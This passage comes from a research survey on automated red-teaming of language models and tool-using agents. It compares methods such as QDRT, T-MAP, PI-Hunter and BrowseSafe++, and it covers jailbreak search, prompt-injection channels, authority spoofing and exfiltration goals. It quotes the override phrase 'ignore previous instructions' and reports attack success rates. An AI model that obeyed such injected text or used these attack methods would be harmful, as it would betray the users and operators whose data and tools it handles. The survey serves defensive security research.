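| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The QDRT paper reports improvements of 25.97 percent in QD-score and 27.63 percent in coverage. These figures match its average relative gains over GFlowNets across the three models. The gain over Rainbow Teaming is much larger, and on Llama-3.1-8B QDRT's QD-score is more than three times as high.

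Nearly all of QDRT's gain over GFlowNets comes from filling more cells with more kinds of attacks. The attacks themselves are about equally toxic. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma-2-9B, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen2.5-7B. QDRT's advantage therefore depends on whether the judges sort attacks correctly.

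Rainbow Teaming targets every cell, so its low coverage here suggests that the judge assigned many prompts to a different cell from the one they were written for. A short run or a weak attacker model could also have left cells empty.

Telling the attacker models which cell to aim for raised coverage even before reinforcement learning. The developers fine-tuned one set of models on example prompts alone and another on the same prompts with their category and style in the instructions. With the better of their fine-tuning methods, adding the category and style raised coverage from 60 to 75 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 69 to 83 percent on Gemma-2-9B and from 73 to 82 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. In the smaller experiments, the buffer with cells improved both QD-score and coverage, and adding the reward for the requested cell improved them further.

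### Can the attacker learn to please the judge?

QDRT trains its attackers on the style judge's probabilities and then uses the same judge to measure how many styles they cover, so the judge's systematic errors affect both training and evaluation. For example, if the judge labels any prompt that contains a job title as Authority Manipulation, the attackers learn to add job titles, which fills that style's cells and raises coverage without any real claim of authority. Checking the prompts with the same judge wouldn't reveal the error, because it would apply the same faulty rule.

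Wang and colleagues tested for this by having a model from another company, Qwen3.6-35B, label the styles of the finished prompts. The QD-scores fell for all the trained attackers. QDRT's went from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma-2-9B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. But its lead over GFlowNets, which had no reward for style, rose from 27 to 34 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 25 percent on Gemma-2-9B, and fell only from 29 to 28 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. If QDRT had mainly learned GPT-4.1's quirks, its lead should have shrunk.

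The relabeling is decent evidence that the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on one judge. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a QD-score can stay the same while individual labels change. If GPT-4.1 calls one prompt Role Play and another Hypotheticals, and Qwen swaps the two, both cells are still full and the total is the same. The share of prompts on which the two judges agreed would have been more informative. Two judges can also make the same mistake. The relabeling also left the category and toxicity scores unchanged, and Llama Guard 3 supplied those in both training and evaluation.

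Nobody compared the style judges with human raters. Wang and colleagues list collecting human feedback to "train or test style judges" as future work, and they acknowledge that errors by a closed commercial judge are hard to diagnose. The smaller experiments also used Llama-3.2-3B as both the style judge and one of the three models under attack.

They also did not test how much the results depend on the choice of categories, which is the most important experiment for anyone choosing axes. When they varied the number of attacker models and how often the program reassigned the styles, the QD-score on Gemma-2-9B stayed between 87.3 and 99.6. They say a different set of styles could change the QD-scores and how fine the cells are, and they leave a systematic study to future work.

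Bradley and colleagues found some evidence that an archive's axes affect more than the properties they measure. When they sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero, many concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two interacted. An attacker model rewarded for an unmistakable claim of authority might similarly write notices that are mostly letterhead and barely contain a request.

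### Noisy descriptors

Quality-diversity research has dealt with unreliable measurements before, mostly in robotics, where the same robot can end up in a slightly different place each time. With one solution per cell, a single lucky measurement can put a solution in the wrong cell and keep better ones out. Bradley and colleagues suggest deeper cells, which hold several solutions, where evaluation is uncertain or subjective, citing work by Flageat and Cully.

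Suppose each label is right 73 percent of the time, the rate at which QDAIF's model agreed with a reader. A cell with one attack then holds the wrong kind of attack 27 percent of the time. If a cell has five attacks and the labeling errors are independent, at least three labels are right 87 percent of the time, and at least one is right 99.9 percent of the time.

Errors in an attack archive are unlikely to be independent, though. Attacks in the same cell often descend from the same parent, and a judge that misreads one will probably misread its relatives. Repeating the question doesn't help much if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. GPT-4's quality ratings of the same poem never differed by more than one point out of ten. Wrong labels from a language model therefore often reflect a consistent bias, whereas a robot's measurements vary at random, and extra depth mainly helps with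 random variation. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different judge models for quality scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes, and the same approach makes sense for labels. Deep cells would still help a person checking the archive, who could read five attacks per cell and see whether they belong together.

Better evidence on how inaccurate axes harm a search comes from *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which learns the axes from judgments of similarity. An evaluator looks at three solutions and says which of two is more like the third, and the method adjusts its axes until similar solutions lie close together. In the robot tasks, a program simulated the evaluator using the robot's true position, so the researchers could compare the learned axes with the correct ones.

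For a robot arm, they sorted every solution the search had produced by its true position. Coverage was 77 percent with the learned axes and 80 percent with the true axes. When they counted only the solutions still in the final archive, coverage fell to 60 percent with the learned axes and stayed at 80 with the true axes. The search with learned axes had found nearly as much, but it discarded some of it because solutions that were really different shared a cell. In a maze task, the learned axes covered 51 percent counting everything found and 27 percent counting only what was kept, compared with 53 percent on both counts for the true axes.

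An attack search can avoid most of this loss by saving every attack it tests and its result, then re-sorting them when the labels improve. Storing text costs almost nothing compared with running an agent. Ding and colleagues also found that QD-score rose with how accurately the learned axes predicted judgments they hadn't been trained on, so a small set of human labels can show in advance whether a judge is good enough. Their evidence comes from simulated judgments about positions, which are much more clear-cut than judgments about whether a notice claims to speak for the operator.

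### ToxSearch-S: groups without names

All of these archives need someone to choose the axes, or at least to judge what is similar. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, instead let the groups form during the search. In a longer follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that a fixed set of categories may miss attacks that fit none of them.

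Their method, ToxSearch-S, looks for prompts that make a model produce toxic text. Each group, or species, has a leader, which is its highest-scoring prompt. The distance between two prompts $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 0.7\, d_{\text{text}}(u,v) + 0.3\, d_{\text{response}}(u,v).$$

The first term is half of one minus the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The second compares the responses by their scores on eight measures from Google's Perspective API, a tool for rating offensive text. A new prompt joins the species of the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve, where it may start a new species.

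For example, with a text similarity of 0.8 and a response distance of 0.3, the total is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16, and the prompt joins the species. If the responses score identically, a similarity of 0.29 is enough. The threshold is loose and embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so two notices that ask for the same project files could well end up in one species even if one poses as the operator and the other as the user. The formula doesn't include delivery channel.

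In the first paper, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species, in five runs each. The follow-up gave ToxSearch-S, the older search and RainbowPlus roughly the same budget of 1,000 evaluations, in seven runs each. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak toxicity, though the differences were not statistically significant. It was also significantly slower to find toxic prompts. RainbowPlus, which uses a named grid, found prompts that were more spread out in meaning, but ToxSearch-S found more separate clusters. These results don't settle whether groups without names work better.

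The number of species also depended on how the program ran, whereas a count of filled cells in a fixed grid, though it can be wrong, means the same thing on any hardware. Running the same search on four processors in parallel instead of one produced significantly more species but no reliable gain in toxicity.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, by the same two researchers, shows how much the grouping of prompts depends on the similarity measure. They sorted 3,139 prompts with two measures, an embedding model and a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another. A density-based method then joined prompts into species through chains of neighbors, so two prompts could share a species without resembling each other. With the embedding model, 1.7 percent of the grouped prompts were in a species about a different topic. With the implication model,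 80.6 percent were, and almost all the grouped prompts fell into one species.

Live searches with the implication model usually ended with nearly all the grouped prompts in one species. This study scored prompts by how strongly OpenAI's moderation model rated the responses as illicit, not by toxicity. In the median run, the 50 best prompts averaged 0.80, the same as with the embedding model, which produced a median of 55 species. Many of the best ungrouped prompts from the implication model's searches were variants of a few starting prompts. Of the 70 in the highest score range, 34 came from a single starting prompt about SQL injection, an attack on databases.

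## T-MAP and PI-Hunter, two searches against tool-using agents

Rainbow Teaming, QDRT and ToxSearch-S score attacks by the text of a chat model's response. An agent can also call tools, such as functions that search files or send email, and an attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent carries out the intended action. The agent may agree to a request and then call the wrong tool or enter an invalid address.

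Two attacks with nearly the same wording can lead to different actions. Suppose one email asks the assistant to forward the project files to an outsider, and another asks it to share them. The assistant might search the files in both cases, then send an email in the first and change the files' sharing settings in the second. A filter on outgoing email would stop only the first. Conversely, a forged operator notice and a plain request may lead to the same two tool calls. A defender therefore can't tell from an archive sorted by wording which actions the attacks produce.

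### How T-MAP uses records of tool calls

*T-MAP* (2026) adapts MAP-Elites to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. The archive keeps Rainbow Teaming's two axes, risk category and attack style, each with eight categories, which gives 64 cells. The risk categories describe the results of actions, such as leaked data, lost property or a disrupted system. The styles include role play, misspellings, forbidding the model to refuse, and Authority Manipulation.

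Authority Manipulation here means posing as a developer, the model's creator or another authority that can override safety rules. This is closer to authority spoofing than Rainbow Teaming's style of the same name is, because a developer ranks above a user in the instruction hierarchy. But the category combines several claimed authorities, so the archive can't show which one works best.

In T-MAP, the attacker acts as the user. The attack prompt is the first message in the agent's task, and there is no separate user request for it to interfere with. T-MAP therefore searches for ways to misuse an agent, not for indirect prompt injections.

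The search starts by writing and running one attack for each cell. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the attacks, diagnoses the runs and judges them, in a five-step loop.

1. Draw a parent from the cells whose attack the agent did not refuse, and draw a target cell at random from all 64.
2. Diagnose both runs, looking for what helped the parent and what held back the attack now in the target cell.
3. Write a new attack for the target cell, using the two diagnoses and a graph of past tool calls.
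4. Run the attack and grade the run. The new attack takes the cell if its grade is higher, and if the grades are equal, the judge compares the two runs.
5. Add the run's tool calls to the graph.

For each pair of consecutive tool calls, the graph records how often that step succeeded and failed, and why. In the Slack environment, for example, listing the channels, searching the messages and then posting a message usually worked, so the attacker model could write a request that called for those steps in that order. It also had instructions to prefer plans of one to four steps.

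The judge grades a run 0 if the agent refuses or calls no tool, 1 if a tool call fails, 2 if the agent completes part of the harmful action, and 3 if it completes all of it. The attack realization rate is the share of attacks in the final archive with a grade of 3.

### What T-MAP found

The T-MAP paper tests attacks on GPT-5-mini through five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The table gives averages over the five. Every method except the first generated 300 attacks for each set.

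| Method | Attack realization rate | Refusal rate | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% | 1.2 |
| Repeated new attempts | 10.0% | 63.1% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 50.3% | 9.2 |
| Evolution as in Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 23.1% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% | 21.8 |

T-MAP's rate ranged from 37.5 percent with the browser to 84.4 percent with the file system. Over three repeated runs, it averaged about 55 percent and the Rainbow Teaming baseline 22 percent, so T-MAP's lead doesn't come from one lucky run. But when Gemma-4-31B wrote the attacks instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, T-MAP's rate in the code environment fell from 56.2 to 18.8 percent. The experiments also ran in sandboxes without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real applications have.

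Human annotators graded 96 of the runs, and their grades correlated with the judge's at 0.83. The judge was somewhat stricter, grading 29.8 percent of the annotators' 3s as 2s. Nobody checked whether the attacks fit their cells, for example whether an attack stored under Authority Manipulation claimed any authority, so the cells are prescribed descriptors with the same weakness as Rainbow Teaming's.

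About 37 of T-MAP's 64 cells (57.8 percent) held a fully successful attack, but T-MAP found only about 22 distinct successful sequences of tool calls, even counting attacks it later discarded. At least 15 successful cells therefore led to the same sequence as another cell. The Rainbow Teaming baseline had about 21 successful cells and 13 sequences, which is nearly the same ratio. T-MAP seems to have found more sequences mainly because more of its attacks succeeded.

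Removing the graph from the method supports this reading. The attack realization rate fell from 58.4 to 45.7 percent, and the share of runs with tool errors rose from 11 to 20 percent. The number of distinct sequences fell only from 23.9 to 21.4, so the graph mostly helps attacks run to completion.

### Tool sequences as an axis

T-MAP points out that an attacker could fill most of the archive by applying different styles to one sequence of tool calls. Using the sequence itself as an axis would prevent this, because attacks with the same sequence would compete for one cell. It would also be a measured descriptor, which code can read from the log without a classifier.

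But there are too many possible sequences. With ten tools and up to four calls, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110. Most of them make no sense, and nobody knows how many are achievable, so coverage would mean little. The sequences also depend on the application, so a cell for the Slack tools would have no counterpart in a banking assistant.

Refusals are another problem, because a refused attack has no tool calls. When the researchers wrote one attack per cell, the agent refused 88 percent of them, or about 56 of 64. With tool sequence as the only axis, all 56 would fall into a single cell, and the search would discard 55 that it might have improved.

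In a prompt-injection attack, the log mixes calls that serve the user's request with calls that serve the attacker, and the attacker's goal largely determines which calls serve the attacker. If the goal is to send project files outside, most successful attacks will search for files and then send or share them, so an archive with both goal and tool sequence as axes would have many empty cells. A sequence of tool names also doesn't distinguish sending a summary to the user from sending it to the attacker.

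The full sequence therefore seems more useful stored with each attack to guide the search than used as an axis. A coarser version could work as an axis in a search that doesn't fix the attacker's goal in advance. For example, code could record whether the agent sent data out, changed stored data, moved money or did none of these.

### PI-Hunter varies the user's request

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) deals with indirect injection, but it searches for user requests instead of attacks. It plants injections from existing benchmarks and attack tools in an agent's email, calendars, files and other sources, then looks for requests that would lead the agent to retrieve and reveal the injected text. The aim is to show developers which sources can bring hostile instructions into their agent.

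PI-Hunter first lists the agent's tools and writes separate requests for each source that might contain outside text. It runs the requests, has a language model check the runs for signs of injection, and rewrites the requests accordingly. Once it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that text or source so the search has to look elsewhere. In one example, a request to list files and check the calendar for project events found nothing. Two rewrites later, the request asked for every matching calendar entry in full, and the agent printed an entry containing a message forged to look like it came from the user.

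Success here means that the injected text was revealed, so an agent that quotes an injection but ignores it counts the same as one that obeys it. The results show where injections can enter an agent, but not which attacks work.

Some of the rewritten requests also change the security problem. In one standard rewrite, the user says that a source contains administrative updates that override earlier instructions. Because the real user has vouched for the source, an agent that follows instructions in an email from that source is partly obeying the user.

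### Entropy over channels and goals

He and colleagues measure diversity separately for sources and injected instructions. The source categories are a version of the delivery channel axis and group tools by function. The Slack environment has four: channels, messages, administration and web. The instruction categories are a version of the attacker goal axis, with six values: data exfiltration, data destruction, system pollution (unauthorized changes to stored data or settings), credential theft, traffic redirection and financial theft.

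For $N$ categories, where $P_i$ is the share of the discovered items in category $i$, diversity is the normalized entropy

$$\text{Div} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \log P_i}{\log N},$$

where an empty category contributes 0. The result is 0 if everything falls in one category and 1 if the categories have equal shares.

Suppose a search finds 40 injections in four source categories. With ten in each, every share is 0.25, the numerator is $\log 4$ and diversity is 1. If 34 are in email and two in each of the others, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and

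$$\text{Div} = \frac{-(0.85 \ln 0.85 + 3 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05)}{\ln 4} = \frac{0.588}{1.386} = 0.42.$$

Coverage is 4/4 in both cases, so entropy shows an imbalance that coverage does not. Entropy adds nothing when an archive keeps one attack per cell and each cell is its own category, because all filled cells have equal shares. It is more useful for an archive that keeps many attacks per cell, as RainbowPlus does, or for a log of every successful attack.

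Entropy doesn't depend on the number or strength of the attacks, so four weak injections, one in each category, would also have a diversity of 1. The maximum can also be impossible to reach. Slack's administration category contains only tools for inviting and removing users, which probably return no outside text. If it counts toward $N$, an even spread over the other three categories has a diversity of only $\ln 3 / \ln 4 = 0.79$.

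Separate entropies for channel and goal can also hide missing combinations. Suppose an archive has four channels and four goals, and every email attack steals data, every calendar attack deletes files, and so on, with equal numbers of each. Both diversities are 1, although the attacks fill only 4 of the 16 cells. Entropy over the 16 cells would be 0.5.

### PI-Hunter's diversity results

The baseline was a language model that posed as a user and talked freely with the agent. The table gives the baseline's diversity and then PI-Hunter's, averaged over five attack types. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks.

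| Agent's model | AgentDojo, sources | AgentDojo, instructions | AgentDyn, sources | AgentDyn, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 0.11 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.78 | 0.37 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.67 | 0.25 → 0.72 |
| Claude-4.6-sonnet | 0.22 → 0.76 | 0.31 → 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.74 |

PI-Hunter found a much wider range of injections than the baseline, but some of this gain comes from finding more of them. On AgentDojo, with Gemini-3.1-pro and the strongest type of attack, the baseline identified 26 percent of the compromised sources and PI-Hunter identified 83 percent. A search that finds only one injection has a diversity of 0, whatever its method. The planted injections also limit diversity, because even a search that found all of them could only match the diversity of the full set.

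A test with Gemini-2.5-pro is more informative about channels. Source diversity was 0.30 when the first requests covered the application in general, 0.33 when they took all the sources into account together, and 0.42 when each request targeted one source. Instruction diversity was 0.27, 0.48 and 0.68 in the same three conditions. These results support Samvelyan and colleagues' argument for aiming at particular cells, at least when the cells are channels.

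He et al. did not measure diversity of claimed authority, although some of their attack types differ in this respect. One has a fake system label, another claims to come from the user, and a third makes no claim about its source.

### No archive by channel or claimed authority

As of late 2026, no published archive appears to define its cells by delivery channel or claimed authority. AI companies may have unpublished ones. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* mentions style and risk category as typical ways to sort attacks, along with unspecified "other behavioral descriptors".

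The attack search in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is the closest in form. It runs MAP-Elites on prompt injections and sorts attacks into cells by length and a diversity feature, so a notice that poses as the operator and one that poses as the user could fall in the same cell.

*AutoPI* (2026) searches a taxonomy of injection techniques for each pair of user task and attacker goal, and by default it stops at the first success. *ASPIRE* (2026) gives its judge the user's cover task, the text placed in the injection slot and the intended harm. Such records could supply a goal axis and perhaps a channel axis.

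*Agent Hacks Agent* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026) comes closest in content. It describes attacks by whether they are direct or indirect and by the attacker's objective, and one of its three test sets covers 26 combinations of the two. But its system, AHA, stores explanations of why attacks work rather than the best attack for each combination. An explanation qualifies only if it has at least three confirmations, a confirmation rate of at least 60 percent and at least one successful attack.

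Mao and colleagues also tested a version of T-MAP adapted to their setup. Each method ran its search on one set of cases, then got one attempt at each new case. Against the coding agent Claude Code, the attacks based on T-MAP's archive succeeded in 56 percent of the direct cases but 4 percent of the indirect cases on AgentDyn. On those indirect cases, AgentDyn's own fixed attacks succeeded in 11 percent and AHA's in 25 percent. The two other adapted search methods succeeded in 4 and 11 percent, so T-MAP's axes may not be the cause of its low rate.

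After the search, Mao and colleagues sorted AHA's explanations into families. The most common, claimed authorization, appeared in 16 of 18 combinations of test set, agent and model. This family covers claims of ownership, administrator status, compliance requirements and prior approval, so it mixes claimed authority with framing.

Some evidence suggests that an attack idea found in one channel can work in another. Explanations learned only from indirect attacks led to success rates of 42 percent on indirect cases and 43 percent on direct cases in a different test set. Explanations learned only from direct attacks led to 50 percent on direct cases but 28 percent on indirect ones. A language model wrote a new attack for each case, so the wording changed along with the channel.

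## BrowseSafe++ and injections found on the public web

An attacker can place text in many parts of a web page, such as a forum comment, a footer or a hidden form field. Agents also read pages in different formats, from the full HTML to a screenshot. An archive with a single delivery-channel category for web pages does not record these differences, which is a problem if an attack that fails in a footer works in a comment.

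Two benchmarks from Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, classify web injections in more detail. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic attacks with 11 attack types, nine placements and three linguistic styles. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended that set from 14,719 pages to 38,675 pairs of pages. Of those pairs, 32,187 contain injections that Perplexity's browser agent encountered on real websites, and the rest keep the older synthetic ones.

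### Labels and clean copies

The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the injection is present. If the attacked and clean pages came from different websites, a detector could score well by recognizing the websites. Each pair also has a user task, its correct result and four labels for the injection.

| Label | Categories | Most common | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack type | 24 | Role manipulation (25%) | Emotional manipulation (14 pages) |
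| Attacker goal | 6 | Unauthorized action (43%) | Propagation (143 pages) |
| Placement | 18 | Inline paragraph (29%) | End of a long document (41 pages) |
| Linguistic style | 3 | Explicit (96%) | Stealth (398 pages) |

Linguistic style would make a poor axis because nearly every injection has the same style. Normalized entropy, the measure He and colleagues used for PI-Hunter, is 0.18 for style and 0.69 for goal.

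Attack type is meant to record how the text persuades the agent, but several of the 24 types describe the attack's goal or language instead. System-prompt exfiltration and phishing-link propagation are goals, and "multilanguage" describes the language. An archive with both attack type and goal as axes would therefore have many cells that can't be filled. Claimed authority has no label of its own and is spread over several types, including fake policy updates, fabricated authorization threads and role manipulation.

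The placement label has a similar problem because it mixes delivery channels (message body, shared document), positions (footer, table cell) and code (hidden form field). An injection in a table cell inside a shared document fits two categories.

### Who assigned the labels

The browser agent's injection classifier and 25 text patterns flagged about 1.15 million candidate pages between September 2025 and September 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged each page twice. A page needed at least four of the six votes for an injection to be kept, and 58,036 production pages passed. A language model replaced real names and text on those pages for privacy but left the injections unchanged.

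Language models also annotated the examples. Human reviewers checked about 10 percent of the rewritten pages for leftover private content, realistic layout and a plausible scenario. Chen and colleagues report no comparison between the models' labels and human labels for attack type, goal, placement or style. When they counted label combinations over time, they kept only injections whose labels agreed wherever the same text appeared, which suggests that identical text sometimes got different labels. They don't say how many they dropped.

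A model's judgment can also change with its prompt. A pair entered the benchmark only if Claude Sonnet 5 judged its clean page benign. When Chen and colleagues later tested Sonnet 5 as a detector, it flagged between 21 and 28 percent of the clean pages as attacks, probably because the detection test used a different prompt. Labels for attack type are harder to judge and could shift in the same way.

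Placement labels have another weakness. If an injection did not show up in all four views of a page, the researchers moved it and tried again, so some labels record where they moved the text. The paper doesn't give the number they moved.

### What makes an injection hard to detect

The four views are HTML, Markdown (plain text with light formatting), a screenshot, and the accessibility tree. Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers as an outline of the page's content and controls. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small detectors trained on the benchmark, one for text and one for screenshots.

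| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 87.4 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 |

Page view hardly affects GPT-6 Astra's score, but it greatly affects a small model reading screenshots. The effect also varies by attack type, which the averages don't show. Between HTML and Markdown, the share of attacks caught fell by 14 to 16 points for preference overrides, tool-availability lures and role manipulation, but only 4 points for injections that openly tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. The full injection was present in both formats, so the drop must come from the text around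 it.

Detectors also catch different attacks in different views. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7 percent of attacks in its best view and 87.7 percent when an alarm in any of the three text views counted as a detection. This rule would also raise false alarms, which Chen and colleagues don't report for this test.

BrowseSafe++ gives no detection results by placement or by language, although in 24.4 percent of the pairs the injection and the page have no language in common. The evidence on both comes from the first benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, detection fell to 76 percent for multilingual attacks, and attacks in HTML comments were easier to detect than those in visible places such as footers. A language model had rewritten the visible text to fit the page, so the wording may explain the difference as much as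 the placement does. The newer test set contains only 64 injections in HTML comments and 59 in footers, too few to settle the question.

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both benchmarks, and its F1 score on HTML fell from 81.0 to 73.9. Its results on BrowseSafe++ imply that it caught about 98 percent of the attacks but also flagged 67 percent of the clean pages. A high detection rate is therefore not very informative without clean controls. GPT-5.5's scores are probably slightly inflated, since it also voted on which pages entered the benchmark.

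### Answers and actions

A model can recognize an injection and still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models a user task on each attacked page and separately asked them to classify the page. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the classification test. The count includes partial compliance, such as adopting a requested tone, so the number of serious failures is smaller. Still, an archive's quality score should depend on what the agent does, not on whether a detector notices the attack.

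BrowseSafe-Adapt shows the sharpest split between easy and hard cases. This search starts with a benchmark injection and rewrites it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks against agents built on seven models. Some goals needed only a change in the agent's answer, while others needed a change in the application, such as an altered file or a sent message.

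| Agent's model | Original injection | Adapted, answer goals | Adapted, action goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 97% | 91% |

The gap ranges from 6 to 53 points and is widest for the two most resistant models. Part of it may come from grading, because a language model judged the answers while the program checked changes to the application directly. The gap is still good evidence for an axis that records whether the attacker needs the agent to act. This axis would be easy to measure, like the coarse version of T-MAP's tool sequences.

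BrowseSafe-Adapt also keeps an archive, which groups attacks by strategy and by the first condition of the goal that the attack failed to meet. For the assistant that reads email, an attack that gets it to open the project files but not to send them would be in a different group from one that it ignores. The search favors groups whose best attack has met more of the goal's conditions, with a bonus for groups it has tried less often. The verifier measures the failed condition, while the attacker model writes its own strategy label. Chen and colleagues seem to distrust those labels, since they instruct the model that diagnoses failures to describe how the attack works rather than accept the label.

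### Injections on the public web

A commercial browser agent encounters only a sample of the injections that attackers write. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two researchers split the matches for review and cross-checked 200 from each share. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

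The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. They found 3,312 more through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. These additional injections can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers found them by searching directly for injection phrases.

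Most of the injections are copies. Grouping similar wordings gives 363 templates, and 54 of them account for 95 percent of all cases. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

An injection can have several objectives. The most common, with 8,894 injections, is to disrupt the system reading the page. Of the rest, 4,093 are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from AI companies, 3,096 to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 to promote a product, source or job candidate. Only 13 are meant to steal data, and 2,632 override the model's instructions for no clear purpose. Many of the "attackers" are probably website owners who want to keep AI scrapers out, because 78 percent of the injections appear in places that the site's operator controls.

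About 87 percent of the injections were invisible to people. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible when the researchers loaded the pages, while 2,703 were concealed, for example by tiny type or by text in the background color. Most of the rest were no longer on the page.

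To test whether the injections still work, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, presented in four formats. The models followed 3.9 percent of the injections when the page was reduced to plain text, 1.1 percent each in HTML and in a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2 percent in the raw server response. Models with at most 8 billion parameters followed 8 percent on plain text.

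Reducing a page to text removes the code that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like ordinary content. Some of the difference between plain text and HTML comes from models failing on long inputs, which happened in 20 percent of the HTML runs. Leaving out failed runs raises the HTML success rate only to about 1.4 percent, so plain text still looks worse. Extraction also removes HTTP headers and code comments, so it blocks some injections while making others more effective. These results come from one summarization task, with about 80 successes in 5,200 runs, and don't show what an agent with tools would do.

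### Placement and page view as axes

Page view describes how the agent reads a page, and the attacker usually doesn't choose it. The same injection has an HTML version and a screenshot version, so a page-view axis would store one attack in up to four cells and inflate coverage. It seems better to test each attack in every view the agent uses and store the results together. If an attack succeeds in 10 percent of attempts on HTML and 40 percent on plain text, the archive can keep both numbers and use the higher one as the attack's quality score.

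Placement is part of the attack, but 18 categories are probably too many. Grouping them by who can write in each place would be useful. Anyone can post a forum comment, a colleague can edit a shared document, and normally only a website's operator controls its HTTP headers. A defender worried about strangers could then focus on the places where strangers can write. Whether the user can see the text is a separate yes-or-no question.

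### Weighting cells by how common they are

A plain QD-score counts every cell equally. A defender might want common attacks to count for more, using

$$\text{weighted score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i Q_i ,$$

where $Q_i$ is the quality of the best attack in cell $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of observed attacks that belong there. The difficulty is that the shares depend heavily on who collected the attacks and how.

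| Share of injections | BrowseSafe++ | Public web |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to steal data | 18% | 0.1% |
| In text written by site visitors | 26% | 1.4% |
| Tell the model to ignore its instructions | 11% | 99% |
| Hidden from users | 8% | 87% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, BrowseSafe++ gives each injection a single attack type, so the phrase "ignore previous instructions" may also occur under other types. The hidden share for BrowseSafe++ is the total for seven of its placements, from HTML comments to image descriptions. But the gaps are too large for differences in definition to explain fully.

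The collection methods explain much of the rest. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that override instructions, so nearly all the injections they found were bound to do so. They present their figures as a lower bound because their search would miss subtler attacks, most attacks in other languages and anything behind a login. Chen and colleagues required each injection to appear in all four views, including the screenshot. This requirement would tend to exclude hidden text or move it somewhere visible. They don't explain how the 486 injections labeled as hidden form fields passed that check.

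With weights taken directly from these shares, data theft would count about 200 times as much in one archive as in the other. A compromise is to mix observed frequency with equal weights,

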